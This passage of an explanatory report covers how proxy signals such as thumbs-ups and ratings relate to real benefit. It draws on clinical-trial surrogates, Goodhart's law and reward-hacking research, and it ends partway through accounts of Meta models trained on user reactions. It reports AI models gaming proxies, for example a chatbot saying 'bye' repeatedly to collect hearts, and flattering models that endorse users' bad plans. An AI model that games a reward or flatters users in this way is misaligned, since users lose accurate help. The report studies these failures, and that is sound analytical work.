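### The class-size case study

To test SLOACI, Fan and colleagues used data from Project STAR, an experiment on class size in 79 Tennessee schools. The outcome was third-graders' test scores, and the proxies were predictions of those scores from nine characteristics of pupils, teachers and schools. Since each pupil was in only one kind of class, Fan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the score the pupil would have had in the other. They then simulated 2,000 experiments and recorded the average number of pupils each design needed before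 the large-sample confidence sequence excluded zero.

| Design | Update every 400 pupils | Update every 50 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal split | 536 | 505 |
| Adaptive split, no proxies | 536 | 502 |
| SLOACI | 527 | 470 |

Only updating every 400 pupils is realistic, because test scores take a year to arrive. On that schedule, SLOACI saves 2%, which is within the simulation's margin of error. It saves 7% when updates happen every 50 pupils. The choice of statistical test mattered far more. When Fan and colleagues used a simple Bonferroni correction for repeated looks instead of the confidence sequence, the fixed design needed 1,000 pupils.

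The comparison may also make SLOACI look better than it is, because the filled-in scores came from the same kind of linear model that it used for its predictions. The proxies were predictions from characteristics the school knew in advance, so the study doesn't show how well SLOACI works with a proxy that measures a person's reaction to the treatment, such as a rating.

### What SLOACI requires

In its basic form, SLOACI needs each user's outcome before it assigns the next user. It can instead update the split in batches, but it still needs some outcomes before enrolment ends to estimate $v_1$ and $v_0$, so a week-long test cannot use three-month retention as the outcome.

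SLOACI also assumes that the company sees a proxy for both arms for every user. Thumbs-ups and return visits can't meet this assumption, because nobody knows how a user would have reacted to the other version. With an automatic judge, the company can have both versions answer a user's prompt, show the user only one answer, and score both. This doubles the computing needed for that prompt, and it works only for the first answer in a conversation, because what the user writes next depends on the answer shown.

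Fan and colleagues state that the method still works, with minor differences, when the company sees only the proxy for the version each user got. This is doubtful because their estimate, as written, uses the proxies for both versions for every user. In the worked example, if every user's outcome is known but the proxy is available only for the version the user got, the lowest possible variance rises from 3.20 back to 4.00, since Kallus and Mao found that such a proxy doesn't make the estimate more precise.

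### Giving more users the better version

Many adaptive experiments are designed to give as many participants as possible the better option during the test. Researchers call these bandit problems, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because the experimenter is like a gambler who has to keep choosing machines while learning which one pays best. A common method, Thompson sampling, gives each version a share of new users equal to the current probability that it is the best.

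If the outcome takes weeks, the experimenter can either wait for it and learn slowly, or learn quickly from a proxy that may be wrong. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a compromise for recommender systems trying out new content, which is to forecast each item's long-term reward and update the forecast as early signals and then final rewards come in. In an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, this method did significantly better than either waiting for the full reward or relying on short-term proxies. A company comparing six model versions has far fewer examples than a recommender system for learning how early signals develop into long-term results.

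A proxy is even more valuable if conditions change about as fast as outcomes arrive, because each outcome then reflects conditions that no longer hold. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, prove that an algorithm can still learn in this situation if it has early signals, in the sense that its total loss from wrong choices grows more slowly than the number of choices. The proof assumes that the link between early signal and long-term outcome stays the same even if everything else changes. A new model version that changed this link would violate the assumption.

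*Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) goes further by adapting a test without observing any participant's long-term outcome. The experimenter chooses what kind of participant to recruit next and how likely that participant is to get the treatment, but all the data on long-term outcomes come from a separate dataset. Known assignment probabilities therefore protect only the estimated effect on the proxy from bias. The estimated effect on the long-term outcome still depends on the link between proxy and outcome in the separate dataset, as it does with a surrogate index.

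A company may also be unsure which proxy to use. First-day ratings arrive sooner than second-week return visits, but probably predict long-term benefit less accurately. In *An Online Meta-Level Adaptive Design Framework with Targeted Learning Inference*, Zhang, Hudson and colleagues (2026) propose a design that chooses among candidate proxies during the experiment. For each proxy, it estimates how participants would have fared if that proxy had set their assignment probabilities, then uses the one with the best estimated outcome.

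The calculation is similar to AIPW. Suppose a user had a 50% chance of getting the new version, got it and later benefited. A design based on ratings would have given this user an 80% chance, and one based on return visits a 30% chance. The simplest form of the calculation weights the user's benefit by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when evaluating the ratings design and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 when evaluating the return-visits design.

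This design accounts for how early a proxy arrives as well as how well it predicts, while a correlation measures only the latter. It is mainly meant to improve outcomes for participants rather than shorten the test, especially where different people need different treatments. It needs some long-term outcomes to arrive before enrolment ends.

### Stopping an arm on an early result

Cancer researchers have long used early measurements to drop treatments that don't seem to work. In *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines*, Royston, Barthel and colleagues (2011) describe trials that compare several treatments with a control on an early outcome, such as the time until the cancer grows. Researchers drop the treatments that show too little advantage and test only the rest on the definitive outcome, usually death.

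This requires less than the surrogacy assumption. A treatment that prolongs life must also improve the early outcome, but the reverse doesn't have to be true. STAMPEDE, a British-led prostate cancer trial, didn't assume its early outcome was a surrogate for survival, as the report on its first results for one drug states (*Celecoxib plus hormone therapy versus hormone therapy alone for hormone-sensitive prostate cancer*).

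STAMPEDE's early outcome was failure-free survival, the time until a blood test or scan showed the cancer returning or growing, or the patient died of it. The trial compared treatments by their hazard ratio, the rate of such events relative to the control arm, so lower is better. *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates* lists the stages:

| Stage | Outcome | Events in control arm | Drop the treatment if its hazard ratio is above |
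|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure-free survival | 113 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Failure-free survival | 216 | 0.92 |
| 3 | Failure-free survival | 334 | 0.89 |
| 4 | Overall survival | 403 | final test |

The early stages can't add false positives, because they only remove treatments. The final test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding that an ineffective treatment prolongs life, and Royston and colleagues estimate that the earlier stages lower this to between 1.2% and 1.7%. But the earlier stages also lower the chance of detecting an effective treatment from 90% to about 83%, even if it improves the early outcome as much as survival. If an effective treatment has no effect on the early outcome, it has at most a 10% chance of passing the third stage. The candid version of the assistant, which gets fewer thumbs-ups but benefits more users, would almost certainly have been dropped by then.

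The savings are large when most treatments fail. In Royston and colleagues' simulations of ineffective treatments, four-stage trials stopped on average after 21% of the planned events if they used an early outcome that occurred twice as often as death, and after 49% if they used the definitive outcome throughout. A real trial of four ovarian cancer treatments, GOG182/ICON5, dropped all four after the first stage. Royston and colleagues estimate that the trial saved about 20 years compared with running four trials in succession with survival as the outcome. Much of that saving must come from testing the four treatments at the same time.

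STAMPEDE also shows that researchers can keep learning about a treatment after dropping it. In 2011 the trial stopped recruiting for two arms that included the drug celecoxib, but it kept following the 623 men already in them. *Adding Celecoxib With or Without Zoledronic Acid for Hormone-Naïve Prostate Cancer* (Mason, Clarke and colleagues, 2017) later reported their survival. With celecoxib alone, the hazard ratio for death was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.20), so the trial probably lost little by stopping.

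The result for celecoxib with a second drug, zoledronic acid, is less clear. The hazard ratio was 0.86 (0.70 to 1.05) overall and 0.78 (0.62 to 0.98) among men whose cancer had already spread. The subgroup result could be due to chance, and the trial was no longer recruiting the men needed to find out. The early outcome, failure-free survival, had also been noisy. With longer follow-up, its hazard ratios were 0.87 and 0.84, both better than the 0.92 the treatments had needed to continue in 2011.

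A company that stops a model version usually moves its users to another one, so it learns even less about the version's long-term effects than STAMPEDE did. It could leave a small group on the stopped version if there is no sign of harm.

### Combining early and late results

Other trial designs use both measurements throughout. *Adaptive Clinical Trial Designs with Surrogates* (Anderer, Bastani and Silberholz, 2022) combines the early and definitive results with evidence from past trials on how the two are related. In simulations based on metastatic breast cancer trials, this design reduced estimated trial costs by 16% with the same error rates. The saving depends on the new drug resembling the earlier ones.

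Russo, Ventz and Trippa (2025), in *A cautious use of auxiliary outcomes for decision-making in randomized clinical trials*, remove this risk for false positives. Past trials influence when their design stops and which patient groups it favours, but the design can use only decision rules that keep the false-positive rate below the limit whenever the treatment doesn't improve the definitive outcome, whatever happens to the early outcome. They cite a brain-cancer drug combination that delayed tumour growth but, according to later studies, didn't prolong life. If a proxy is misleading in this way, their design wastes time and may miss effective treatments, but it doesn't lead to approval of ineffective ones more often than the limit allows.

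The time a company saves depends on how many versions it can drop. Suppose it tests six candidates against its current model, with 1,000 new users a day split equally among the seven arms. Detecting a two-point gain in benefit requires 9,800 users per arm, which takes 69 days of enrolment. If the company drops four candidates after two weeks because of their ratings, the remaining three arms enrol users more than twice as fast, and enrolment ends after 37 days. But if benefit takes three months to measure, the whole test takes about 127 days instead of 159, a saving of 20%. To save more, the company would have to launch a version before its outcomes arrive, which again relies on the surrogacy assumption.

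## How can training a model on the proxy change what the proxy means?

Training a model on thumbs-ups changes it in whatever ways bring in more of them. Some changes will make its answers more useful, while others may only make them more pleasing. Both raise the thumbs-up rate, and a surrogate index learned on older versions predicts the same gain in benefit for both.

### The effect in two parts

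Let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be the distributions of the proxy among users of the current and new versions, and let $m_0(s)$ and $m_1(s)$ be the two links. An arm's average outcome is its link averaged over its own users, so the true effect is

$$\tau = \int m_1\,dF_1 - \int m_0\,dF_0.$$

Now add and subtract $\int m_0\,dF_1$, the average outcome that the new version's users would have if the old link still held for them:

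$$\tau = \underbrace{\int m_0\,(dF_1 - dF_0)}_{\text{old link applied to the change in the proxy}} + \underbrace{\int (m_1 - m_0)\,dF_1}_{\text{average link shift}}.$$

A surrogate index learned on older versions estimates only the first part. It contains no information about $m_1$, so its prediction stays the same however large the second part is. (The error formula that Athey and colleagues derived weights the shift differently, because they assumed a second dataset whose link is a blend of the two arms' links.)

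In the running example, the new version raises thumbs-ups from 50% to 60%. The last column of the table shows what happens if only 54% of the new version's thumbs-up users benefit.

| | Current version | New version, same link | New version, shifted link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who give a thumbs-up | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of them who benefit | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Share of the others who benefit | 40% | 40% | 40% |
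| Share of all users who benefit | 50% | 52% | 48.4% |

The first part of the formula is still a gain of 2 points. The link shift is 0.6 × (−6) = −3.6 points, so the true effect is a loss of 1.6 points.

A modest shift can cancel the predicted gain because it affects many more users than the gain does. The gain comes from the extra 10% of users who give a thumbs-up, each of them 20 points more likely to benefit, which adds 2 points overall. The shift applies to all 60% who give one, so a fall of 2/0.6 = 3.3 points in that group's chance of benefiting cancels the gain.

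The shift can also be favourable. If the new version makes fewer of the errors that users don't notice, more people benefit at every rating, and the index underestimates the improvement.

### How the link can change

The simplest cause is that training affects the outcome in a way the proxy doesn't capture. Suppose training makes answers shorter and users like them just as much, but the shorter answers leave out warnings that some people needed. The share of users who benefit then falls, both among those who give a thumbs-up and among those who don't, but the ratings don't show the decline.

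Training can also teach a model to earn the reaction without providing the benefit. Suppose the new version agrees with users' plans more often, and as a result ten in every hundred users give a thumbs-up who otherwise wouldn't have. If they are typical of users who wouldn't have given one, four of the ten benefit. The thumbs-up group then contains 30 + 4 = 34 people who benefit out of 60, or 56.7%. This fall of 3.3 points exactly cancels the predicted gain. Changing only who gives a thumbs-up can't cause a loss, so for the figure to drop to 54%, the version must also leave some people worse off, perhaps by endorsing bad plans that the current version would have corrected.

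The same limit applies when the mix of users who react changes. The friendlier version described earlier drew more of its thumbs-ups from people with vague tasks but changed nobody's benefit. Under that version, the share who benefit falls from 60% to 58.3% among users who give a thumbs-up, and from 40% to 37.5% among the rest. The average link shift is 0.6 × (−1.67) + 0.4 × (−2.5) = −2 points, which cancels the 2-point gain predicted from the thumbs-up rate, so the true effect is zero.

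Finally, training can push the proxy beyond the range seen in past data. Suppose users of older versions came back between one and five times in their first week, and each extra visit was associated with 3 points more benefit. If a model trained on return visits brings people back 15 times, the index can only extrapolate, predicting 30 points more benefit than at five visits. No user of the older versions came back that often, so there are no data for estimating $m_0(15)$, and even the first part of the formula is a guess. Someone who comes back 15 times may find the assistant invaluable or may still be trying to get a working answer.

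### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call the example with the loss of 1.6 points a surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the proxy, and a better proxy goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* defined the term and showed that several earlier formal definitions of a surrogate don't rule out the paradox.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together do:

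1. Outcomes tend to be better at higher values of the proxy.
2. The treatment raises the proxy across its whole distribution, so that the share of people above any given value doesn't fall.
3. At every value of the proxy, outcomes under the treatment are at least as good as without it.

Conditions 1 and 2 keep the first part of the formula from being negative, and condition 3 does the same for the link shift. A company can check condition 1 on its existing users and condition 2 in a week-long test. Condition 3 concerns outcomes under the new version, which the company doesn't yet have, so it has to rely on judgment.

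*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed to guide that judgment. They are whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly, whether something else might explain why the proxy and the outcome are correlated, and whether the treatment might change the proxy in different people from those whose outcome depends on it.

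A new version can raise the average proxy and lower the average outcome, even when the proxy improves the outcome and the version affects the outcome only through the proxy. Suppose half of an assistant's users are learning a language, and each extra weekly visit raises their later test score by 2 points. The other half only want entertainment, and their visits don't affect their scores. If a new version lowers the learners' weekly visits by one and raises the others' by three, average visits go up by one and average scores go down by one point.

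An A/B test can't show directly whether the users whose proxy improved are the ones whose outcome improved, because each user gets only one version. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address this in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* by planning for the worst case. They consider a wide range of ways in which a person's results under the two treatments might be related, given what a trial shows about each arm separately, and choose the rescaling of the proxy that does best under the least favourable one. If the data can't rule out that proxy and outcome move in opposite directions, the rescaled proxy shrinks towards zero and is effectively ignored. Because the method is cautious, it sometimes discards a proxy that would have predicted well.

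### The arrhythmia trial

The best-known surrogate paradox involves encainide and flecainide, two of the heart drugs mentioned earlier. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for sudden death, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

The trial first gave each patient a drug and recorded their heartbeat. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of 2,309 patients responded with fewer extra beats, and only these patients were randomly assigned to drug or placebo. Everyone who stayed on a drug had already shown the desired effect on the proxy. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final counts as 63 of 755 (8.3%) on the drugs and 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo.

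If the old link between extra beats and death had held, fewer patients would have died on the drugs than on placebo. Instead, the death rate on the drugs was 4.8 percentage points higher, so the change in that link must have added at least 4.8 points. Most of the extra deaths weren't from an unrelated side effect. In the preliminary report, 33 patients on the drugs and 9 on placebo had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, the events that suppressing extra beats was meant to prevent.

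A link shift is specific to a treatment and a group of people. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the trial's result too broadly, extending it to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. Similarly, a company that finds a harmful shift in one model version can't conclude that every version with more thumbs-ups has one.

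### Choosing among finished versions

The doctors in the trial chose existing drugs based on their effect on the proxy. A company does something similar when it builds ten versions of a model without using ratings and launches the one with the most thumbs-ups. This is often reasonable, even with a mediocre proxy.

Suppose that the true effects of possible versions on the proxy and the outcome are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. If both effects are measured in standard deviations from their means, a version's expected effect on the outcome is half its effect on the proxy. The version with the best proxy effect out of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, and therefore 0.77 above the mean on the outcome. It has about a one in five chance of being worse on the outcome than a typical version. Choosing from 100 versions instead of ten raises the average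 gain on the outcome to 1.25 standard deviations.

This depends on the normal distribution. Suppose a proxy measures benefit perfectly except for one version in a hundred, which uses a trick that raises its proxy by ten standard deviations without changing its benefit. Across versions, this proxy has a correlation of 0.71 with benefit. The table compares it with a proxy that has the same correlation but normally distributed errors.

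| Average gain in benefit, in standard deviations | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 1.09 | 1.78 |
| Rare, large errors | 1.39 | 1.09 |

With ten candidates, the proxy with rare errors is better because usually no candidate has the trick. With 100, at least one candidate has it 63% of the time, and that candidate wins regardless of its quality. The company then gains less from choosing among 100 candidates than from choosing among ten. Stronger selection can therefore affect two proxies with the same correlation quite differently.

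### Goodhart's law

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern summed up the problem as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is the usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* defines the effect more narrowly, as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse.

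El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this happens in a simple model. The measure is the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and the error is independent of the goal. They keep only the options in the top fraction α on the measure, then ask what happens to the goal as α shrinks. The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare:

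| Goal | Error | Average goal under stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |

When the measure and the goal are normally distributed, their correlation among the selected options falls towards zero very slowly as selection gets stricter. If it is 0.71 among all options, it is still about 0.3 among the top 1% and 0.2 among the top 0.01%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm.

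A power law makes very large errors much more common than a normal distribution does. Because the goal here is bounded, an extremely high score must be almost entirely error. The error is independent of the goal, so the options with the largest errors are no better than average, and the goal falls back to its average at extreme scores. If the goal has no upper limit and a thicker tail than the error, the measure instead becomes more reliable at the top.

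For a bounded goal with power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting a fraction no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. By this rule, safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995 between proxy and goal. The rule would be far too strict for normally distributed errors, where a correlation of 0.5 was enough for a useful gain, and a company rarely knows which kind of error it has.

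Whether the error is independent of the goal matters as much as how thick its tails are. With independent errors, selection in this model can lose everything it gained, but in the limit the company is no worse off than if it had chosen at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that it assumed independence to show that all the gain can disappear even then, and that earlier work had covered harm from trade-offs between proxy and goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang let the error depend on the goal and found a case in which the goal becomes infinitely bad, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal. In that case, the errors of the worst options have the thickest tail.

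*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption more generally. If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection on the proxy keeps improving the goal, however the two are correlated. In another example, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail gives no general protection. A company would therefore want to know whether the versions that users overrate most also serve them worst, which seems quite possible when a model wins approval by hiding its mistakes.

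El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users come to want more of whatever they have been shown. The measure understated the strength of this habit but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Out of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest score on the goal was 56,539. This is a toy model, but it shows how far short of the goal selecting on a measure can fall with that many candidates.

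### What training adds

A company that compares ten finished versions of a model can pick only from the behaviour those versions already have. Training on the proxy repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever scores higher, so if there is a way to win approval without helping, the model is much more likely to learn it. A company that launches the best-rated of ten versions each month, then builds the next ten from the winner, is in effect also training on ratings, but more slowly.

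The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The company trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the main model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* why such a penalty can help. They define a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true reward under the original model's behaviour. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the original model.

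A short calculation shows the idea. Put each answer's proxy score S and true benefit Y on a scale where both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the original model, with correlation *r*. Then Y = *r*S + *e*, where *e* averages zero and is uncorrelated with S. Training changes how often the model gives each answer, and the gain in benefit is

$$\Delta Y = r\,\Delta S + E_{\text{new}}[e].$$

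If the old link is a straight line, these are the same two parts as before, and the last term is the average link shift. Write *p* for an answer's probability under the original model and *q* for its probability after training. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$E_{\text{new}}[e] \ge -\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(q-p)^2}{p}.$$

The quantity χ² measures how far training has moved the model from the original. Suppose *r* = 0.9 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, benefit must rise by at least 0.46 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the same rise in the proxy no longer rules out a loss. If the trained model gives an answer that the original never would, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee about benefit.

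Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for models that act over many steps, and tested the idea on simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic, blood-sugar control and a language model. In each case the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but unrestrained training broke the correlation and left the true reward below its starting level. Penalising χ² allowed the true reward to improve.

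Most companies penalise a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but this penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a model that behaves normally except that, with small probability *c*/*t*, it gives an answer scoring above some huge value *t*. These rare answers raise the average score by about *c*. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such answers were not very rare to begin with, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. The model can reach any average score this way without becoming more useful. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of benefit, and benefit has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes benefit grow without limit.

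Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two small open reward models. The 1.4-billion-parameter model's scores looked roughly normally distributed on random strings of text. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores looked roughly normal on text written by a language model but were ambiguous on random strings. On the whole, this suggests light-tailed errors. But Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of benefit, so their reassuring result for light-tailed errors may not apply.

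### How far optimisation can go

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised a model against the smaller ones. The true reward, as scored by the first reward model, at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the optimised model's starting point and later declined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

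Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the effect of the amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons between answers, and *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling, and only more data can.

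They tested this with a judge of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They optimised by generating up to 8,192 answers to a prompt and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest, or by using a smoother version of the same selection. The best true reward grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the data. This explained 95% to 99% of the variation, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. More data helps slowly, since √log M rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000.

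Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising against a reward model resembles picking the best of many normal draws using noisy comparisons. In this benign case, the company gains less than it hoped but still gains. The theory gives a ceiling on the gain but doesn't predict how far the true reward falls if the company keeps optimising.

The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the ratings themselves are a flawed measure of benefit, which is the most important problem for thumbs-ups. Its reward models were wrong because they had learned from limited data and sometimes mispredicted the judge, whose preferences were defined as the truth. With enough ratings, a company could train a reward model that predicts thumbs-ups perfectly. But if users also give thumbs-ups to flattery, training on that model would still change how thumbs-ups relate to benefit, and more ratings of the same kind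 wouldn't help.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that reward hacking has mostly been harmless and fixable in practice. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, slightly wrong objective tends to produce a catastrophe, and that limiting its capability by the right amount gives good results. The practical lesson for an assistant trained on ratings is that some training on the proxy can help even if a lot of it would do harm.

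### When training on the proxy does no harm

One could object that if the model affects the outcome only through the proxy, the link between the two can't shift, and a company that trains on the proxy is training on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the medical version of this ideal, in which a treatment affects survival only through the surrogate.

In their work on newspaper discounts, Yang and colleagues proved that the assumptions that let a surrogate index measure an effect also let a company use it to choose the best policy. Choosing a policy requires slightly weaker assumptions than measuring an effect, since the index only has to separate the people who gain from those who lose.

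Even this weaker condition fails when a company can't give the treatment to everyone who would gain from it. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that carries over to an assistant with an expensive reasoning mode, which the company can afford for only half its users. Suppose the mode raises ratings by 5 and benefit by 1 for beginners, and ratings by 3 and benefit by 5 for experts, so everyone gains on both measures. If beginners and experts are equally common, a rule trained on ratings gives the mode to the beginners, whose benefit rises by 1 each. Choosing users at random would have raised benefit by an average of 3 for each user given the mode.

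The newspaper's policy also had far less freedom than a language model in training. It only assigned each subscriber one of at most six fixed offers, such as a thank-you email or a discount. Surrogacy had to hold only for those offers, because training could not create a new one that made subscribers open more articles without making them more likely to stay. In the second experiment, Yang and colleagues kept assigning some offers at random so that they could update the policy if subscribers' behaviour changed.

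For a language model, every behaviour that training might produce, including behaviour that no past version has shown, would have to affect the outcome only through the proxy. The company would also need to know how the proxy relates to the outcome over the whole range that the proxy might reach, and the model would have to be unable to change the measurement without changing what it measures. These conditions are plausible if the company trains only for speed while the answers stay the same, or if the outcome is that a program passes a fixed set of tests and the reward comes from running those tests properly. In the second case the proxy is practically the outcome, which fits an earlier proof, cited by Laidlaw and colleagues, that under a strict definition a proxy that can never mislead training must be the true reward itself, up to a change of scale.

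Most proxies fall short of this, but a company that only wants to know whether a version is better can tolerate a link shift smaller than the predicted gain. It can tolerate a larger shift when the proxy and the outcome are more strongly related. If the gap in benefit between users who give a thumbs-up and the rest were 60 points instead of 20, the same rise in thumbs-ups would predict a gain of 6 points, and the shift would have to be three times as large to turn the improvement into a loss.

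## What happened when companies trained deployed models on user signals?

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have published accounts of four deployed models that they trained at least partly on users' reactions. A version trained this way may raise the reactions that the reward model predicts without improving users' actual reactions, or it may improve the actual reactions without benefiting anyone. An A/B test that counts reactions can reveal only the first failure.

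| Model | Training signal | A/B test metric | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Predicted Love reactions | Love reactions | Retention, benefit |
| Meta's AI characters | Annotators' preferences, with some predicted user reactions | Engagement over seven days | Later engagement, benefit |
| Cursor's Composer | Users' responses to its code | Edits kept, dissatisfied replies, speed | Later quality of the code |
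| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Thumbs ratings, among other rewards | Thumbs ratings, preferences, usage | Flattery, benefit |

### Love reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about one answer in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to attract more Love reactions.

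Han and colleagues first looked for a signal that predicts retention, which they defined as activity between 8 and 14 days after a user's first day. Users whose share of hearted answers on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in the share of thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, while for thumbs-downs the odds were 7% lower. They adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked it may still have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

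Even if Love reactions caused retention, this relation would predict almost no gain in retention from the test that followed. The largest increase in Love reactions was 28%, which adds only 0.028 percentage points to a base of 0.1%. If half of users are retained, an odds ratio of 1.08 per ten percentage points predicts a retention gain of about 0.005 percentage points, or one extra user in 18,600. Detecting that gain with the usual power would take about 1.35 billion users per arm. Any effect of the new version on retention that didn't come through Love reactions could easily be many times as large, in either direction.

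Meta then trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether an answer would get a Love reaction. To check it, Han and colleagues had ten past versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score from the reward model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions Meta had seen in live tests. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on Love reactions, so the correlation shows only that the score works for such versions. Han and colleagues also warn that retention is much harder to predict from an answer, and that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

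For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of the model that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions. Training also rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety and penalized them for moving too far from the original model. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
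| Change in predicted reactions | – | +18% | +33% |
| Change in real reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model still predicted reactions fairly well after Meta trained on it. Reactions rose somewhat less than predicted, but both predictions fall inside the confidence intervals of the live results (about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one).

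Those intervals are too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though Meta randomised users. If correlation within users raised the variance by 18%, the moderate version's gain would no longer be significant. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. It comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, so a difference in scores can be converted into how often annotators would prefer one answer to the other. The larger fall, a gap of 0.25, means they would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. Both losses are noticeable but modest, assuming the helpfulness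 score is still accurate.

The goodbyes arose because people often leave a Love reaction as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, and suggest rewarding predicted Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is also high.

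However, goodbyes explain little of the rise in reactions. The aggressive version used "bye" in about two more answers per hundred than the baseline. If each of those answers was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would account for about 2 points of the 28% rise. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may have been better off with a warmer assistant, but the number of hearts doesn't show whether they were.

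Responses from both trained versions also contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. This may matter more than the goodbyes, because a closing question gives the user a reason to continue. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they were related to retention, yet report no effect on retention from the A/B test.

### Eight versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta used a different training signal for its AI characters, which came mainly from annotators who chose the more engaging of two answers. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on these choices and used the models' scores to train each new version. They used predictions of users' reactions only to help select training examples. The A/B tests measured engagement, which was the company's goal but not the direct training reward.

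Before each launch, the team calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old one's. One set of prompts came from ordinary users and another from internal testers. The table compares these win rates with the live results.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
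|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
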